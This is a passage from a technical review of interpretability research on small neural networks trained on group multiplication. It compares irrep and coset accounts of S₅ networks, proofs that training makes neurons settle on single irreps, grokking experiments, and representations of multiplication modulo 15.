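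An active neuron therefore rules out every candidate that moves the object in place 5 to place 1. An inactive one is ambiguous, because ReLU also sets negative sums to zero. For example, if a brings the object in place 4 to place 1, the sum is −4 and the neuron is inactive, even though ab does not make that move. A second neuron with all the signs reversed is active in these cases. Together the two compute |L(a) + R(b)|, which is zero only when ab makes the move.

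There are 25 possible moves, one for each pair of a starting place and a final place. Knowing which of these moves ab makes is enough to identify ab, so a network can find the answer by elimination, without multiplying matrices.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, and compared every neuron with every subgroup of the relevant group (156 for S₅ and 1,455 for S₆). For over 99.2 per cent of neurons, the variances within the cosets of some subgroup added up to less than the neuron's total variance. For the vast majority, the ratio of that sum to the total was below one in a million. Removing the neurons for which no subgroup reduced the variance in this way left the accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks. Apart from the sign irrep, Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the embeddings store irrep matrices or that the neurons multiply them.

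### Why characters fit both accounts

The network's scores cannot settle this dispute. Suppose a network scores c by counting how many of the 25 moves c shares with ab, which is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place. This count equals the standard character plus 1, so even if the network only counted shared cosets, its scores would correlate perfectly with a character. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for families of subgroups whose cosets involve mainly one irrep.

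The ablations have the same weakness. The 5-by-5 matrix that shuffles a list has a 1 in row i and column j exactly when the permutation moves the object in place j to place i. Each of its 25 entries therefore shows whether the permutation belongs to a particular coset. The matrix splits into the standard irrep ρ and a constant, so removing the entries of ρ(ab) also removes all information about these cosets. The two teams were partly describing the same 16 dimensions in different coordinates.

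The teams' observations about single neurons are more informative, and each account fails to explain one of them. The neurons' inputs are constant on cosets, which they wouldn't need to be if neurons only had to supply irrep matrices for multiplication. Each neuron also stays within a single irrep, which it wouldn't need to do if it only had to detect cosets. For example, functions that are constant on the cosets of a certain ten-element subgroup of S₅ can mix four irreps, but Stander and colleagues found neurons for this subgroup that used one five-dimensional irrep in some runs and the other five-dimensional irrep in others.

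Stander and colleagues also tested their account by altering the networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated these interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group has no exact cosets to use, so the coset algorithm cannot work. Both columns show average accuracy over 128 runs.

| Intervention | S₅ | Addition modulo 53 |
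|---|---|---|
| none | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| swap the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| reverse the sign of both L and R | 100% | 99.69% |
| reverse the sign of L only | 0% | 0% |
| replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| add noise with mean 1 to the activations | 88% | 49.80% |
| add noise with mean −1 to the activations | 98% | 83.17% |

The interventions had effects in the same direction, so they do not show that the S₅ networks use cosets. Stander and colleagues had emphasized the effect of replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which lowered the loss on S₅ from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. It also lowered the loss for addition modulo 53. Wu and colleagues explain this by writing ReLU(x) as half of x plus half of |x|. The first half cancels when the output map adds up the neurons, so using |x| alone doubles the scores. Doubling the scores reduces the loss of any network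 that is already accurate.

### One formula for both

Wu and colleagues looked for the structure that both teams had missed. In their account, each circuit uses a finite set B of vectors inside an irrep, and the group's matrices only permute these vectors. The standard irrep of S₅ contains such a set, with five vectors evenly spaced in four dimensions. Networks trained on the permutations of four objects learned the corners of a tetrahedron, and those trained on the 60 even permutations of five objects learned the corners of an icosahedron.

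There is one neuron, or a few that act as one, for each pair of vectors u and v in B. All the neurons for an irrep share another vector, p, which training determines. The circuit's score for c is

−Σ uᵀρ(c)v · ReLU[uᵀρ(a)p − pᵀρ(b)v],

where the sum runs over all pairs u and v. The expression inside ReLU is the neuron's input and −uᵀρ(c)v is its output weight. Each neuron therefore measures the irrep's action along one direction for a and one for b, and compares the two numbers.

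The coset neuron above is one term of this sum. For the standard irrep, let the i-th vector in B have 4/5 in place i and −1/5 elsewhere. Let u be the first vector in B, v the fifth, and p = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4). Then uᵀρ(a)p is L(a), the entry of p at the original place of the object that a moves to place 1, and −pᵀρ(b)v is R(b). The output weight is −4/5 for candidates that move the object in place 5 to place 1, and +1/5 for all others.

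We can also check that the whole circuit gives the right answer. Let p(k) be the k-th entry of p, and let b(j) be the place to which b sends the object in place j. Adding up the 25 neurons gives c a score equal to a constant minus five penalties, one for each starting place j:

ReLU[p(a⁻¹(c(j))) − p(b(j))].

If c = ab, then a⁻¹(c(j)) = b(j), so every penalty is zero. For any other c, the five differences inside the brackets still add up to zero, because each entry of p appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Whenever the entries of p are distinct, these differences are not all zero, so at least one is positive and c scores lower than ab.

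These scores are not characters, because a character has the same value for all ten swaps. With p = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), a candidate one swap away from the right answer loses 2, 4, 6 or 8 points, depending on the swap. A short calculation shows that the standard character would explain about 53 per cent of the variance in this circuit's scores. This mismatch may be part of why characters left 15 per cent of the variance unexplained in the network of Chughtai and colleagues.

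Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's weights for one input fit the formula exactly when they stay within one irrep and are constant on the cosets of a subgroup. Neither property implies the other. The standard character stays within one irrep but is not constant on the cosets of any nontrivial subgroup, because it reaches its maximum only at the identity. A function that is 1 on one coset and 0 elsewhere is constant on cosets but combines the trivial irrep with at least one other.

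The formula also helps to explain which irreps networks tend to learn. A full circuit needs a neuron for each pair of vectors in B, so the number of neurons is the square of the size of B. The smallest possible B has 5 vectors in the standard irrep and 10 in its product with the sign, so the circuits need 25 and 100 neurons. In the six-dimensional irrep, the smallest B has 20 vectors and would need 400 neurons, over three times as many as the network has. This is consistent with no network having learned that irrep. One of the five-dimensional irreps contains a set of six vectors, which correspond to the six cosets of a 20-element subgroup. This was the first subgroup that Stander and colleagues recognised in a neuron.

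### Accuracy bounds as a test of the explanation

Wu and colleagues tested the formula by trying to prove that trained networks are accurate. They wrote a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation of them and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates the margin by which the correct answer outscores the others. It then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Whenever the margin is larger than the possible difference, the real network must answer correctly.

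If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee is still true but weak. A good explanation should also save time over running the network on all 14,400 questions. In the idealised network, the scores depend only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, so the correct answer's lead is the same for every question and the program can calculate it just once.

| Method, applied to 100 networks trained on S₅ | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
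|---|---|---|
| try every question | 100% | 2.20 s |
| use the formula | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| use the formula, counting only the 55 networks that fit it | 91.7% | – |
| use the coset account | 0% | – |

The guarantee averaged 50.4 per cent, but it was at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks and close to zero for about half. Wu and colleagues found departures from the formula in 45 networks. In some, p was not the same for all neurons, and these networks had larger weights and higher losses. Others lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors, and Wu and colleagues suspect that the remaining neurons approximate the full sum, much as neurons approximate an integral in modular addition. Such departures occurred in 48 per cent of networks for the permutations of four objects and 78 per cent for the even permutations of five.

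The zero for cosets is weaker evidence than it looks. The coset account does not specify the output weights or the exact values of L and R, so the program had to assume the worst about them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. The result shows only that the coset account is incomplete. Every network they examined, including those the formula did not explain, had neurons that were both confined to one irrep and constant on cosets.

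Work on other groups also finds cosets. In *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, McCracken, Wei and colleagues report neurons that concentrate on exact or approximate cosets, as in modular addition. *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication* adds that groups of these neurons form Cayley graphs, which link each group element to those reached by multiplying it by a few chosen elements. Each graph narrows down the answer, and the number of graphs a network needs grows only logarithmically. In *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure*, McCracken and Ayestas (2026) found neurons that respond only to cosets. Elementary p-groups combine independent cyclic groups of the same prime size. They are commutative, so results on them, like those on modular addition, cannot distinguish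 between the two accounts.

### Real and quaternionic irreps

Irreps come in three types, according to which real linear maps commute with all their matrices. For a real irrep, the simplest type, only multiples of the identity do. All the irreps of S₅ are of this type. For a complex irrep, such as the rotations of a clock hand by multiples of 30 degrees, the commuting maps also include rotations. For a quaternionic irrep, they form a four-dimensional system called the quaternions. A quaternionic irrep with two complex dimensions needs four real ones, because no choice of coordinates makes all its two-by-two matrices real.

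The type of irrep affects a neuron's weights. One can write the weight for the input a as tr(ρ(a)A), where ρ is the irrep and A is a fixed matrix. In preliminary experiments, Wu and colleagues found that A has rank one for real irreps, two for complex irreps and four for quaternionic ones. A neuron therefore singles out one direction only when the irrep is real.

A character can't always reveal the type, because it records only traces. For example, the matrices

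(0 1; 1 0) and (0 −1; 1 0),

with rows separated by semicolons, both have trace zero. The first squares to the identity and the second to minus the identity. This is the difference between two groups of 104 elements. The dihedral group consists of the 52 rotations and 52 reflections of a regular 52-sided polygon, and repeating a reflection restores the polygon. The dicyclic group has the same rotations, but repeating one of its other 52 elements gives a half-turn. The two groups have identical tables of characters, with 4 one-dimensional and 25 two-dimensional irreps over the complex numbers. In the dihedral group all 25 are real, while in the dicyclic group 12 are real and 13 are quaternionic.

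### Two groups with the same characters

*Irreducible representations versus cosets* (Brook Stefanou, June 2026) uses this pair of groups to look for differences that characters cannot capture. It is one person's project, published on a personal website and a discussion forum, and it covers only this pair. In the main experiment, Stefanou trained small one-layer transformers on both groups with the same settings and seeds. One report covers 38 seeds, and a later one covers 138.

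Stefanou first tested for cosets by training a linear probe to predict, from the network's activations, which coset contained the product ab. Such probes often reached 100 per cent accuracy, but this is weak evidence for cosets because the irreps that the network already uses may contain the same information. As a control, a second probe therefore received only those irreps, typically four or five of the 29. Giving it all 29 would have made the comparison meaningless, because together they can express any function on the group. In 27 seeds where both groups' networks had generalised, the activation probe was slightly less accurate than the control on average, by 0.055 for the dihedral group and 0.044 for the dicyclic group. The larger sample of 105 such seeds also showed no advantage for cosets.

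This result fits the formula of Wu and colleagues, in which coset information is part of how the irreps act. It is limited evidence against the coset account because the probes covered only normal subgroups, whose left and right cosets coincide. The neurons that follow one object in S₅ use subgroups that are not normal. The subgroups generated by single reflections, which are the main difference between the subgroups of the dihedral and dicyclic groups, are not normal either. Probes also can't establish whether the network uses the information they detect.

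The groups differed most in how quickly networks learned them. On the dihedral group, 129 of 138 networks generalised, after a median of 18,500 passes through the data. On the dicyclic group, 112 of 138 generalised, after a median of 37,700 passes, and 17 of the 26 failures only memorised the training questions. The quaternionic irreps usually formed last in the dicyclic networks, which suggests that they cause the delay, but nobody has tested this by intervention. Networks without attention also learned the dicyclic group more slowly, in about 15,800 passes compared with 5,700 for the dihedral group. However, transformers four times as wide took about equally long on both groups in a trial of four seeds each, so the delay may depend on the size of the network.

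The last measurement compared two fits to the network's scores, one using all the entries of ρ(abc⁻¹) and one using only its trace. The gap is the extra share of variance that the full matrices explain.

| Networks | Matched seeds | Dihedral gap | Dicyclic gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| transformers, smaller sample | 27 | 0.074 | 0.055 | 0.25 |
| transformers, larger sample | 105 | 0.063 | 0.038 | 0.0019 |
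| without attention, larger sample | 31 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.0005 |

Stefanou called the smaller sample's result "a real null, not an underpowered one", but the larger sample contradicted this. The difference between the groups rose only from 0.019 to 0.025, and 27 seeds were too few to detect it reliably. The later p-values may be somewhat too low, because the samples grew after the earlier results were known. Agreement between two architectures makes chance a less likely explanation.

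The gap ran in the opposite direction from Stefanou's prediction, and no one has explained why yet. It is also weak evidence for matrix multiplication, since the formula of Wu and colleagues produces scores that are not characters even though no neuron multiplies matrices. The experiment shows that networks can treat two groups differently when all their characters are the same, so a list of characters does not fully describe what the networks learn.

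### Copies for the neurons, irreps for the linear layers

The formula for S₅ also shows how irreps can persist through a layer of ReLU neurons, which generally mixes them. If we replace the input a with ga, where g is any permutation, the neuron for the pair u and v receives the input that the neuron for ρ(g)⁻¹u and v received before. Changing a or b in this way therefore only shuffles the inputs among the 25 neurons. Gibson and colleagues proved that a ReLU layer must have this arrangement to respect a finite group, and the rotated curve detectors in InceptionV1 have it too.

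The activations of the 25 neurons form a representation of the group of pairs of permutations, one acting on each input. This representation splits into irreps of dimension 1, 4, 4 and 16. The first is the total activation, and each four-dimensional irrep depends on only one input. The output weights −uᵀρ(c)v sum to zero over u and over v, so only the 16-dimensional irrep contributes to the output. The neurons are natural units for the ReLU step, where the group permutes them as copies of one another, and the irrep is the natural unit for the linear step that follows.

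Training also determines which copies of an irrep a network uses, so the irrep's name alone does not specify what the network has learned. The standard irrep occurs four times in the space of functions on S₅, and symmetry gives no preferred way to separate the copies. The shared vector p selects one copy, because the functions uᵀρ(a)p, with p fixed, span only four of the block's 16 dimensions. In the networks where p varied between neurons, Wu and colleagues found that its values stayed in a plane, which corresponds to two copies.

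The evidence does not support the literal claim that neurons multiply one irrep matrix by another. A neuron in the formula only adds two projections and applies ReLU. The layer as a whole does contain the product, since Chughtai and colleagues recovered ρ(ab) for the standard irrep from the activations with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. In the 55 per cent of S₅ networks that fit the formula, strong evidence supports the broader claim that the network uses the group's action on irreps to find its answer. In the others, irreps and cosets still describe the individual neurons, but nobody has fully explained how those neurons combine to give the right answer.

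## Proofs that training on group multiplication selects irreps

Reverse-engineering shows what a network has learned, but not whether training had to produce it. Chughtai, Stander, Wu and their colleagues found neurons that were each confined to one irrep, but this could have been a by-product of particular settings. Several theorems now derive the same structure from the task and the training method. The most detailed one describes how a neuron's weights go from their random start to a single irrep, and shows that the neuron ends up with only part of that irrep.

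### One neuron, one irrep

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, extend their earlier work on modular addition to every finite group. Each neuron in their two-layer network has three lists of weights, with one entry per group element: u for the first input, v for the second and w for the answer. For the inputs a and b, the neuron adds

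w(c) × (u(a) + v(b))²

to the score of each candidate answer c. The square takes the place of ReLU, and training uses the whole multiplication table.

Each list is a function on the group, so its Fourier component for an irrep of dimension d is a d-by-d matrix. Let U, V and W be these matrices for the three lists. He and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 over the random initial weights, a neuron's components shrink to zero for every irrep except one and its complex conjugate. (The conjugate has to survive too because the weights are real.) The surviving matrices have rank one, meaning that all the rows of each are multiples of a single row. They also match across layers:

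W ∝ VU, U ∝ V†W, V ∝ WU†,

where each constant of proportionality is positive.

For a cyclic group the matrices are single complex numbers, and the three conditions reduce to the requirement that the angle of W is the sum of the angles of U and V. When U and V have the same angle, W has twice that angle, as in networks that add modulo p.

### The quantity that training increases

Early in training, all the scores are close to zero, and the loss is then nearly linear in them. It falls when the right answers score above the average answer. Expanding the square gives u(a)² + v(b)² + 2u(a)v(b). The first two terms raise right and wrong answers equally when summed over the whole table, so they cancel. What remains is, up to a constant factor, the average over all a and b of

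w(ab) u(a) v(b),

leaving out the constant part of each list. He and colleagues call this the neuron's energy. After the Fourier transform it becomes

Ω = Σ d tr(W†VU),

with one term for each irrep other than the trivial one, which sends every element to 1. No term contains two different irreps. Each neuron climbs its own energy, and at this stage the neurons do not affect one another.

The training method keeps the length of each list fixed, so the irreps compete for a fixed sum of squares. The energy multiplies three weights together, so dividing that sum among irreps lowers the energy. If two frequencies of a cyclic group share it equally, each has 1/√2 of the full size and contributes (1/√2)³, or about 0.35, of the maximum energy that one frequency could reach alone, for a total of about 0.71. The same arithmetic explains the rank. If the matrices of a four-dimensional irrep spread their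 sum of squares equally over four directions, each direction has half the full size and contributes an eighth of the maximum, for a total of one half.

Training could still stall where the energy is flat but not at a peak. The proof by He and colleagues rules out such points. For each irrep, the differences between the squared sizes of U, V and W shrink while the energy is positive and grow while it is negative. If a neuron settled at a negative energy, these differences would either grow forever, which is impossible under the fixed budget, or have been exactly zero at the start, which has probability zero. A related argument covers neurons that keep only the constant part of their weights.

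The other level points contain several irreps, a matrix of higher rank, or active irreps whose energies add up to zero. He and colleagues show that all of them are saddles, where the energy still rises in at least one direction. The set of starting points from which a neuron flows into a saddle has zero volume, so random initial weights almost surely avoid it, which leaves only the peaks with one irrep and rank one.

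### What the proof assumes

The theorem does not cover grokking, because the training data include every question and leave none unseen. It also treats training as a continuous flow in two stages. The first changes the direction of each list of weights, and the second freezes the directions and increases the scale of the output. The linear approximation of the loss stays accurate for any fixed period if the initial scores are small enough, but the theorem describes the limit of endless training under that approximation.

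Even if each neuron settles on a single irrep, the network may not give the right answers. A proof by He and colleagues establishes perfect accuracy only for very wide networks on commutative groups in which no irrep except the trivial one equals its own conjugate. In these networks, the neurons divide evenly among the irreps. For inputs a and b, the network's scores are, apart from a constant, proportional to 2 for the right answer, 1 for a combined with itself and 1 for b combined with itself. For example, when the network adds 4 and 9 modulo 15, the right answer, 13, scores 2 on this scale, while 8 and 3 each score 1.

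For noncommutative groups, the evidence of accuracy is experimental. The main test used a group of 21 transformations of the integers modulo 7, each of which multiplies by 1, 2 or 4 and then adds a number. The group has three one-dimensional and two three-dimensional irreps. The network reached full accuracy, each neuron that He and colleagues plotted kept one conjugate pair of irreps, and the matrices approached rank one.

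The rank-one statement needs an exception for quaternionic irreps. With real weights, a neuron's matrix for the two-dimensional irrep of the eight-element quaternion group has the form

(α β; −β̄ ᾱ),

where the bar marks the complex conjugate. Its determinant is |α|² + |β|², so it has rank two unless it is zero. This agrees with the preliminary finding of Wu and colleagues that quaternionic irreps need a higher rank than the other types. The theorem's claim to cover any finite group is therefore slightly too broad, although the exception doesn't affect S₅, whose irreps are all real.

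### An irrep spread over many neurons

In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Group Representations*, a plain-language account of the proof, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that a neuron keeps a "rank-one slice" of its irrep. For a real irrep ρ, this means that u(a) = xᵀρ(a)y for some fixed vectors x and y, so the neuron keeps a single number from the matrix ρ(a). For example, the number L(a) in the S₅ neuron described earlier shows which object the permutation a moves to place 1, but not where the other four objects go.

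A network needs many such numbers to use the whole irrep. The score for answer c is the character of abc⁻¹, a sum of d³ products, each with one matrix entry for a, one for b and one for c. Two neurons with squared activations can multiply a pair of numbers, because (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. Computing the character exactly this way takes 2d³ neurons, or 128 for the standard irrep of S₅. The ReLU circuit of Wu and colleagues uses only 25, but each neuron still has only one slice.

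Rank one means that each neuron selects a line within its irrep's block, but the task does not favour that line over others. If we relabel a as ga, b as bh and the answer as gabh, the multiplication table stays the same, while each neuron's line generally moves to another with the same energy. The random initial weights determine which line a neuron reaches, so rank one does not clearly support the one-dimensional view of features. The neurons in a circuit share an irrep, and each neuron belongs to just one irrep and its conjugate. The unit in these networks is therefore larger than a neuron, and the theorem gives a clean way to sort the neurons into units.

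### The network with the largest margin

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) derived the same structure earlier, in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, by studying which network is best rather than how training reaches it. They use the same kind of squared neurons. A network's margin is the smallest amount, across all questions, by which the right answer's score exceeds the highest score of any wrong answer, for a fixed total size of the weights. When training includes a small penalty on large weights, the best solution's margin approaches the largest possible value as the penalty shrinks to zero.

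Morwani and colleagues prove that in any network with the largest margin for addition modulo a prime, every neuron has a single frequency and every frequency appears in some neuron. Networks whose weights mix many frequencies can also answer every question correctly, but with smaller margins. The proof averages the correct answer's lead over all questions and shows that each neuron contributes a sum of products of three Fourier coefficients, one from each of its three lists of weights. This sum equals the energy used by He and colleagues, up to a constant, so the budget argument applies here as well.

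For groups with only real irreps, a similar theorem implies that each neuron uses one irrep and that all the nontrivial irreps occur. The theorem requires a condition on the characters that holds for the groups of permutations of up to five objects. If the condition fails, the network may need only some of the irreps. The theorem also requires at least 2d³ neurons for each nontrivial irrep of dimension d, which adds up to 1,190 for S₅, the group of permutations of five objects. Networks that Morwani and colleagues trained on S₅ approached the predicted margin and used more neurons for the larger irreps.

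The prediction that every irrep occurs fails for most of the networks in earlier sections, which used only a few irreps. The main S₅ network of Chughtai and colleagues had 128 neurons, far too few for this solution. The measure of weight size also differs from ordinary weight decay because it adds up the cubes of the neurons' weight norms rather than the squares. The closest match in design is the one-hidden-layer networks without a trained embedding that McCracken and colleagues studied, which are nearly the same and did learn every frequency. The restriction of each neuron to a single irrep seems to depend less on these details. With ReLU and ordinary weight decay, the strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90 per cent of a neuron's Fourier power, compared with almost 100 per cent for neurons with a squared activation.

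### When the output must not change

Tasks other than multiplication also lead to irreps. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that take a function on a group as input and give the same output when the group shifts that function. For example, the input might be the brightness at each point of a ring, and the output a label that stays the same when the brightness pattern is rotated.

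Shifting the input has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way, so the shifted weights must compute the same function as the original ones. Marchetti and colleagues assume that weights of equal size that compute the same function can differ only by a unitary matrix at each neuron. Every shift g therefore multiplies a neuron's weights by some unitary matrix ρ(g). Applying two shifts in a row multiplies their matrices, so ρ is a group representation. The proof also assumes that the neuron's weight matrices span the whole space of d-by-d matrices. The matrices of a reducible representation never span that space, so ρ must be an irrep.

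If the weights are also orthonormal, together they form the group's Fourier transform, and a researcher can recover an unknown group's multiplication table from them. Marchetti and colleagues did this for three groups of six or eight elements. When they added noise with a standard deviation of up to about 0.5 to training data with a standard deviation of 1, most runs still succeeded.

In this theorem a neuron can hold a whole irrep, but only because the design gives it matrix-valued weights of the right size. The neurons of He and colleagues output one number each, so several must share an irrep. The theorem also uses complex weights, while most networks use real ones. The assumption about equal functions holds for some simple networks, but Marchetti and colleagues do not know whether it holds for attention layers. The theorem also does not cover waves confined to a small patch of an image,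 which are common in the early layers of image networks.

### Products of many elements

*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) returns to multiplication but uses sequences of k elements. Its two-layer network starts with weights close to zero and learns one irrep at a time. Most neurons stay near zero while their weights slowly turn towards the most useful irrep. Some then grow quickly and remove that irrep's share of the error, and the others begin turning towards the next, so the loss falls in steps. The proof assumes that several neurons grow at once and stay within their irrep while growing.

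The network encodes each group element as a shifted copy of a fixed list of numbers, x. The next irrep it learns is the one with the highest value of

‖x̂[ρ]‖ᵏ⁺¹ / (Cd)^((k−1)/2),

where ‖x̂[ρ]‖ is the largest factor by which x's Fourier component for ρ stretches a vector, and C is 1 if the irrep equals its own conjugate and 2 otherwise. The encoding can therefore put any irrep first. With one-hot inputs the numerator is the same for all irreps, and those of low dimension come first. For k = 2, the formula then gives 1/√(Cd), which is also the greatest energy an irrep can reach in the theorem of He and colleagues, up to a constant.

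Computing the product of k elements in a single step takes many neurons. The construction of Marchetti and colleagues uses (k+1)2ᵏdᵏ⁺¹ neurons for each irrep of dimension d. For the standard irrep of S₅, that is 768 neurons for two elements and 8,192 for three. A recurrent network, which processes one element at a time, can compute the product with a number of neurons that does not grow with k. In their recurrent solution, the matrix that passes information from step to step never mixes different irreps, so the network processes each irrep separately throughout the sequence. They do not prove that training finds this solution, though recurrent networks trained on a family of commutative groups came close to it.

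### A subspace computed before training

These theorems describe what neurons do. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) use the multiplication table to calculate in advance which part of the input space a network needs. They studied ReLU networks trained on 40 per cent of the table for S₅. The networks fitted the training entries after a median of 390 steps but took 64,050 to reach 95 per cent accuracy on the other entries.

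Relabelling the group's elements by left or right multiplication does not change the task. Jeong and colleagues prove that the only subspaces of the input space left unchanged by both kinds of relabelling are sums of isotypic blocks. They then look for a faithful set of irreps, meaning a set that distinguishes all the group's elements, with the smallest total dimension. For S₅, the 16-dimensional block of the standard irrep and the block of its product with the sign irrep are equally good choices, and they call either one a target subspace.

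They tested this by forcing the embeddings and the output weights to stay in a chosen subspace throughout training.

| Subspace | Dimensions | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole space | 120 | 100% | 100% |
| target subspace | 16 | 100% | 100% |
| random subspace | 16 | 14.0% | 0.8% |
| main directions of a trained network | 16 | 100% | 96.9% |
| half of the target subspace | 8 | 35.7% | 23.4% |
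| cosets of one subgroup | 5 | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Networks in the target subspace passed 95 per cent accuracy on the test questions after 150 steps, before they had fitted the training set. Just starting closer to the subspace also helped. Jeong and colleagues rotated the initial embeddings towards the target in a set of runs, fitted a curve to those runs, and used it to predict the delay for ordinary training. They predicted 63,158 steps, which was off by 1.4 per cent.

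In other experiments, rotating the embeddings towards the target at training step 5,000 made networks generalise 2.4 times as fast, while an equally large rotation towards a random subspace made them generalise only 1.1 times as fast. These results support the computational claim more directly than the theorems do, because the experiments changed how well the embeddings match an irrep's block and measured the effect on learning.

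Jeong and colleagues also removed every faithful irrep, which leaves S₅ networks with only the sign. The sign narrows each answer to 60 equally common candidates, so accuracy over the full table cannot exceed 1/60. Across 163 restricted networks on four tasks, none exceeded its limit on its own test questions, and most settled close to the limit calculated for the full table. The limit follows from the missing information, whatever the network does later, so this result is weak evidence about how ordinary networks learn.

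The claim that a network must use a whole block is less certain. In the formula of Wu and colleagues, each input passes through only four of the standard block's 16 dimensions, yet the answer is always right. But the two inputs use different sets of four, and the output weights span all 16. Restricting both inputs and the output to the same small subspace rules out this circuit, which may be why the coset subspace did so badly. The 20 unrestricted networks didn't always fill the block either. The median share of their embeddings inside it was 90.5 per cent at the end of training, but eight finished between 33 and 57 per cent and still generalised fully.

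The construction requires inputs on which the group acts explicitly, such as one-hot encodings of group elements. It does not extend to language models, where any symmetry must come from the statistics of text.

### Which irreps win

The theorems explain why a neuron settles on one irrep much better than they explain which one it will be. For S₅, two of the theoretical considerations point in opposite directions:

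| Irrep of S₅ | Share of random initial weights | Priority for products of two | Priority for products of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign | 0.8% | 1 | 1 |
| each of dimension 4 | 13.3% | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| each of dimension 5 | 20.8% | 0.45 | 0.040 |
| dimension 6 | 30.0% | 0.41 | 0.028 |

With one-hot inputs, the formula in *Sequential Group Composition* gives small irreps higher priority. Random initial weights favour large irreps, because the blocks of large irreps fill more of the input space. When He and colleagues trained networks on the permutations of four objects, more neurons learned the larger irreps, although the smaller ones can reach a higher energy. They attribute this to the advantage that random initial weights give the larger irreps. The two results are compatible, since the first concerns the order in which a network learns its irreps and the second concerns how many neurons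 learn each one.

At first, the ReLU networks of Jeong and colleagues followed the ordering by dimension. At step 10,000 the sign irrep accounted for 96 per cent of the part of the scores that the group's characters explain, although it can't solve the task. A four-dimensional irrep overtook it only near the end of the delay. It was the same one in all 20 runs, even when the other four-dimensional irrep had a slightly larger share of the initial weights. Jeong and colleagues could reverse the outcome by raising the other's initial share from about 13 to 18 per cent, but they do not know why the same irrep otherwise dominates so consistently.

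The energy is the same for both irreps, because multiplying all three of a neuron's lists by the sign turns one irrep into the other and leaves w(ab)u(a)v(b) unchanged. The signs cancel because the sign of ab is the product of the signs of a and b. The preference must therefore come from something the theorem of He and colleagues leaves out, and ReLU is an obvious candidate. In the formula of Wu and colleagues, the standard irrep needs a much smaller ReLU circuit than its product with the sign. The preferred irrep in these runs was the one that earlier teams had found in coset circuits, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

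*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists the general question as an open problem for mathematicians: what is the probability that training selects each set of irreps, given the group, the network's width and the strength of its weight decay? A solution would have to explain why the selected irreps varied between random seeds in the experiments by Chughtai and colleagues.

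## Multiplication modulo a composite number, where inverses are missing

Adding modulo a number and permuting objects can both be undone. The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues proposed for finite groups relies on this, because it scores each candidate answer c with the inverse matrix ρ(c)⁻¹. Multiplication modulo a composite number cannot always be undone. For example, 3 × 4 and 3 × 14 both equal 12 modulo 15, so knowing the 3 and the 12 is not enough to recover the other factor.

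### Four small groups modulo 15

An inverse of 3 modulo 15 would be a number x for which 3x leaves a remainder of 1. But 3x is a multiple of 3, and subtracting 15s from it always gives another multiple of 3, so the only possible remainders are 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12. Multiples of 5 lack inverses for the same reason. Therefore, seven of the residues 0 to 14 have no inverse.

No useful group representation can cover all fifteen residues. Since 0 × a = 0, the matrices would have to satisfy ρ(0)ρ(a) = ρ(0). If ρ(0) is invertible, cancelling it makes ρ(a) the identity matrix for every a.

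Inverses do survive locally. If we sort the residues by the factors they share with 15, each of the resulting layers is a group under multiplication:

| Layer | Residues | Identity | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| multiples of neither 3 nor 5 | 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 11, 13, 14 | 1 | C₂ × C₄ |
| multiples of 3 only | 3, 6, 9, 12 | 6 | C₄ |
| multiples of 5 only | 5, 10 | 10 | C₂ |
| multiples of both | 0 | 0 | one element |

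In the second layer, 6 is the identity, because modulo 15, 6 × 3 gives 3, 6 × 9 gives 9 and 6 × 12 gives 12. The inverse of 12 within this layer is 3, because 12 × 3 = 36, which is 6 modulo 15. In the third layer, 10 is the identity, because 10 × 5 gives 5, and 5 is its own inverse, because 5 × 5 gives 10.

Multiplication can move an element down the table but never back up. For example, 4 × 3 = 12 moves from the first layer to the second, and 3 × 5 = 0 moves to the last. Everitt (2019), in *The sympathetic sceptic's guide to semigroup representations*, describes local inverses using maps that move some objects and drop the rest. A second map can return the moved objects but can't restore the dropped ones.

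### Irreps with zero matrices

The residues modulo 15 form a monoid, a set with an associative multiplication and an identity but not necessarily inverses. A representation of a monoid follows the same multiplication rule as a group representation, but its matrices need not be invertible. *On the irreducible representations of a finite semigroup* (Ganyushkin, Mazorchuk and Steinberg, 2007) gives a short proof of a classical theorem that every irrep of a finite monoid comes from an irrep of one of the groups inside it. The four groups here have 8, 4, 2 and 1 complex irreps, 15 in total.

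One example is the group {3, 6, 9, 12} under multiplication modulo 15. Repeated multiplication by 3 takes 6 to 3, then to 9, 12 and back to 6, so the group is a cycle of four elements. One of its irreps represents 6, 3, 9 and 12 as rotations of a plane by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. To extend this irrep to another residue, we first multiply the residue by 6. For instance, 7 × 6 gives 12, so 7 acts as a rotation by 270 degrees. But 5 × 6 gives 0, which is outside the group, so 5 acts as the zero matrix.

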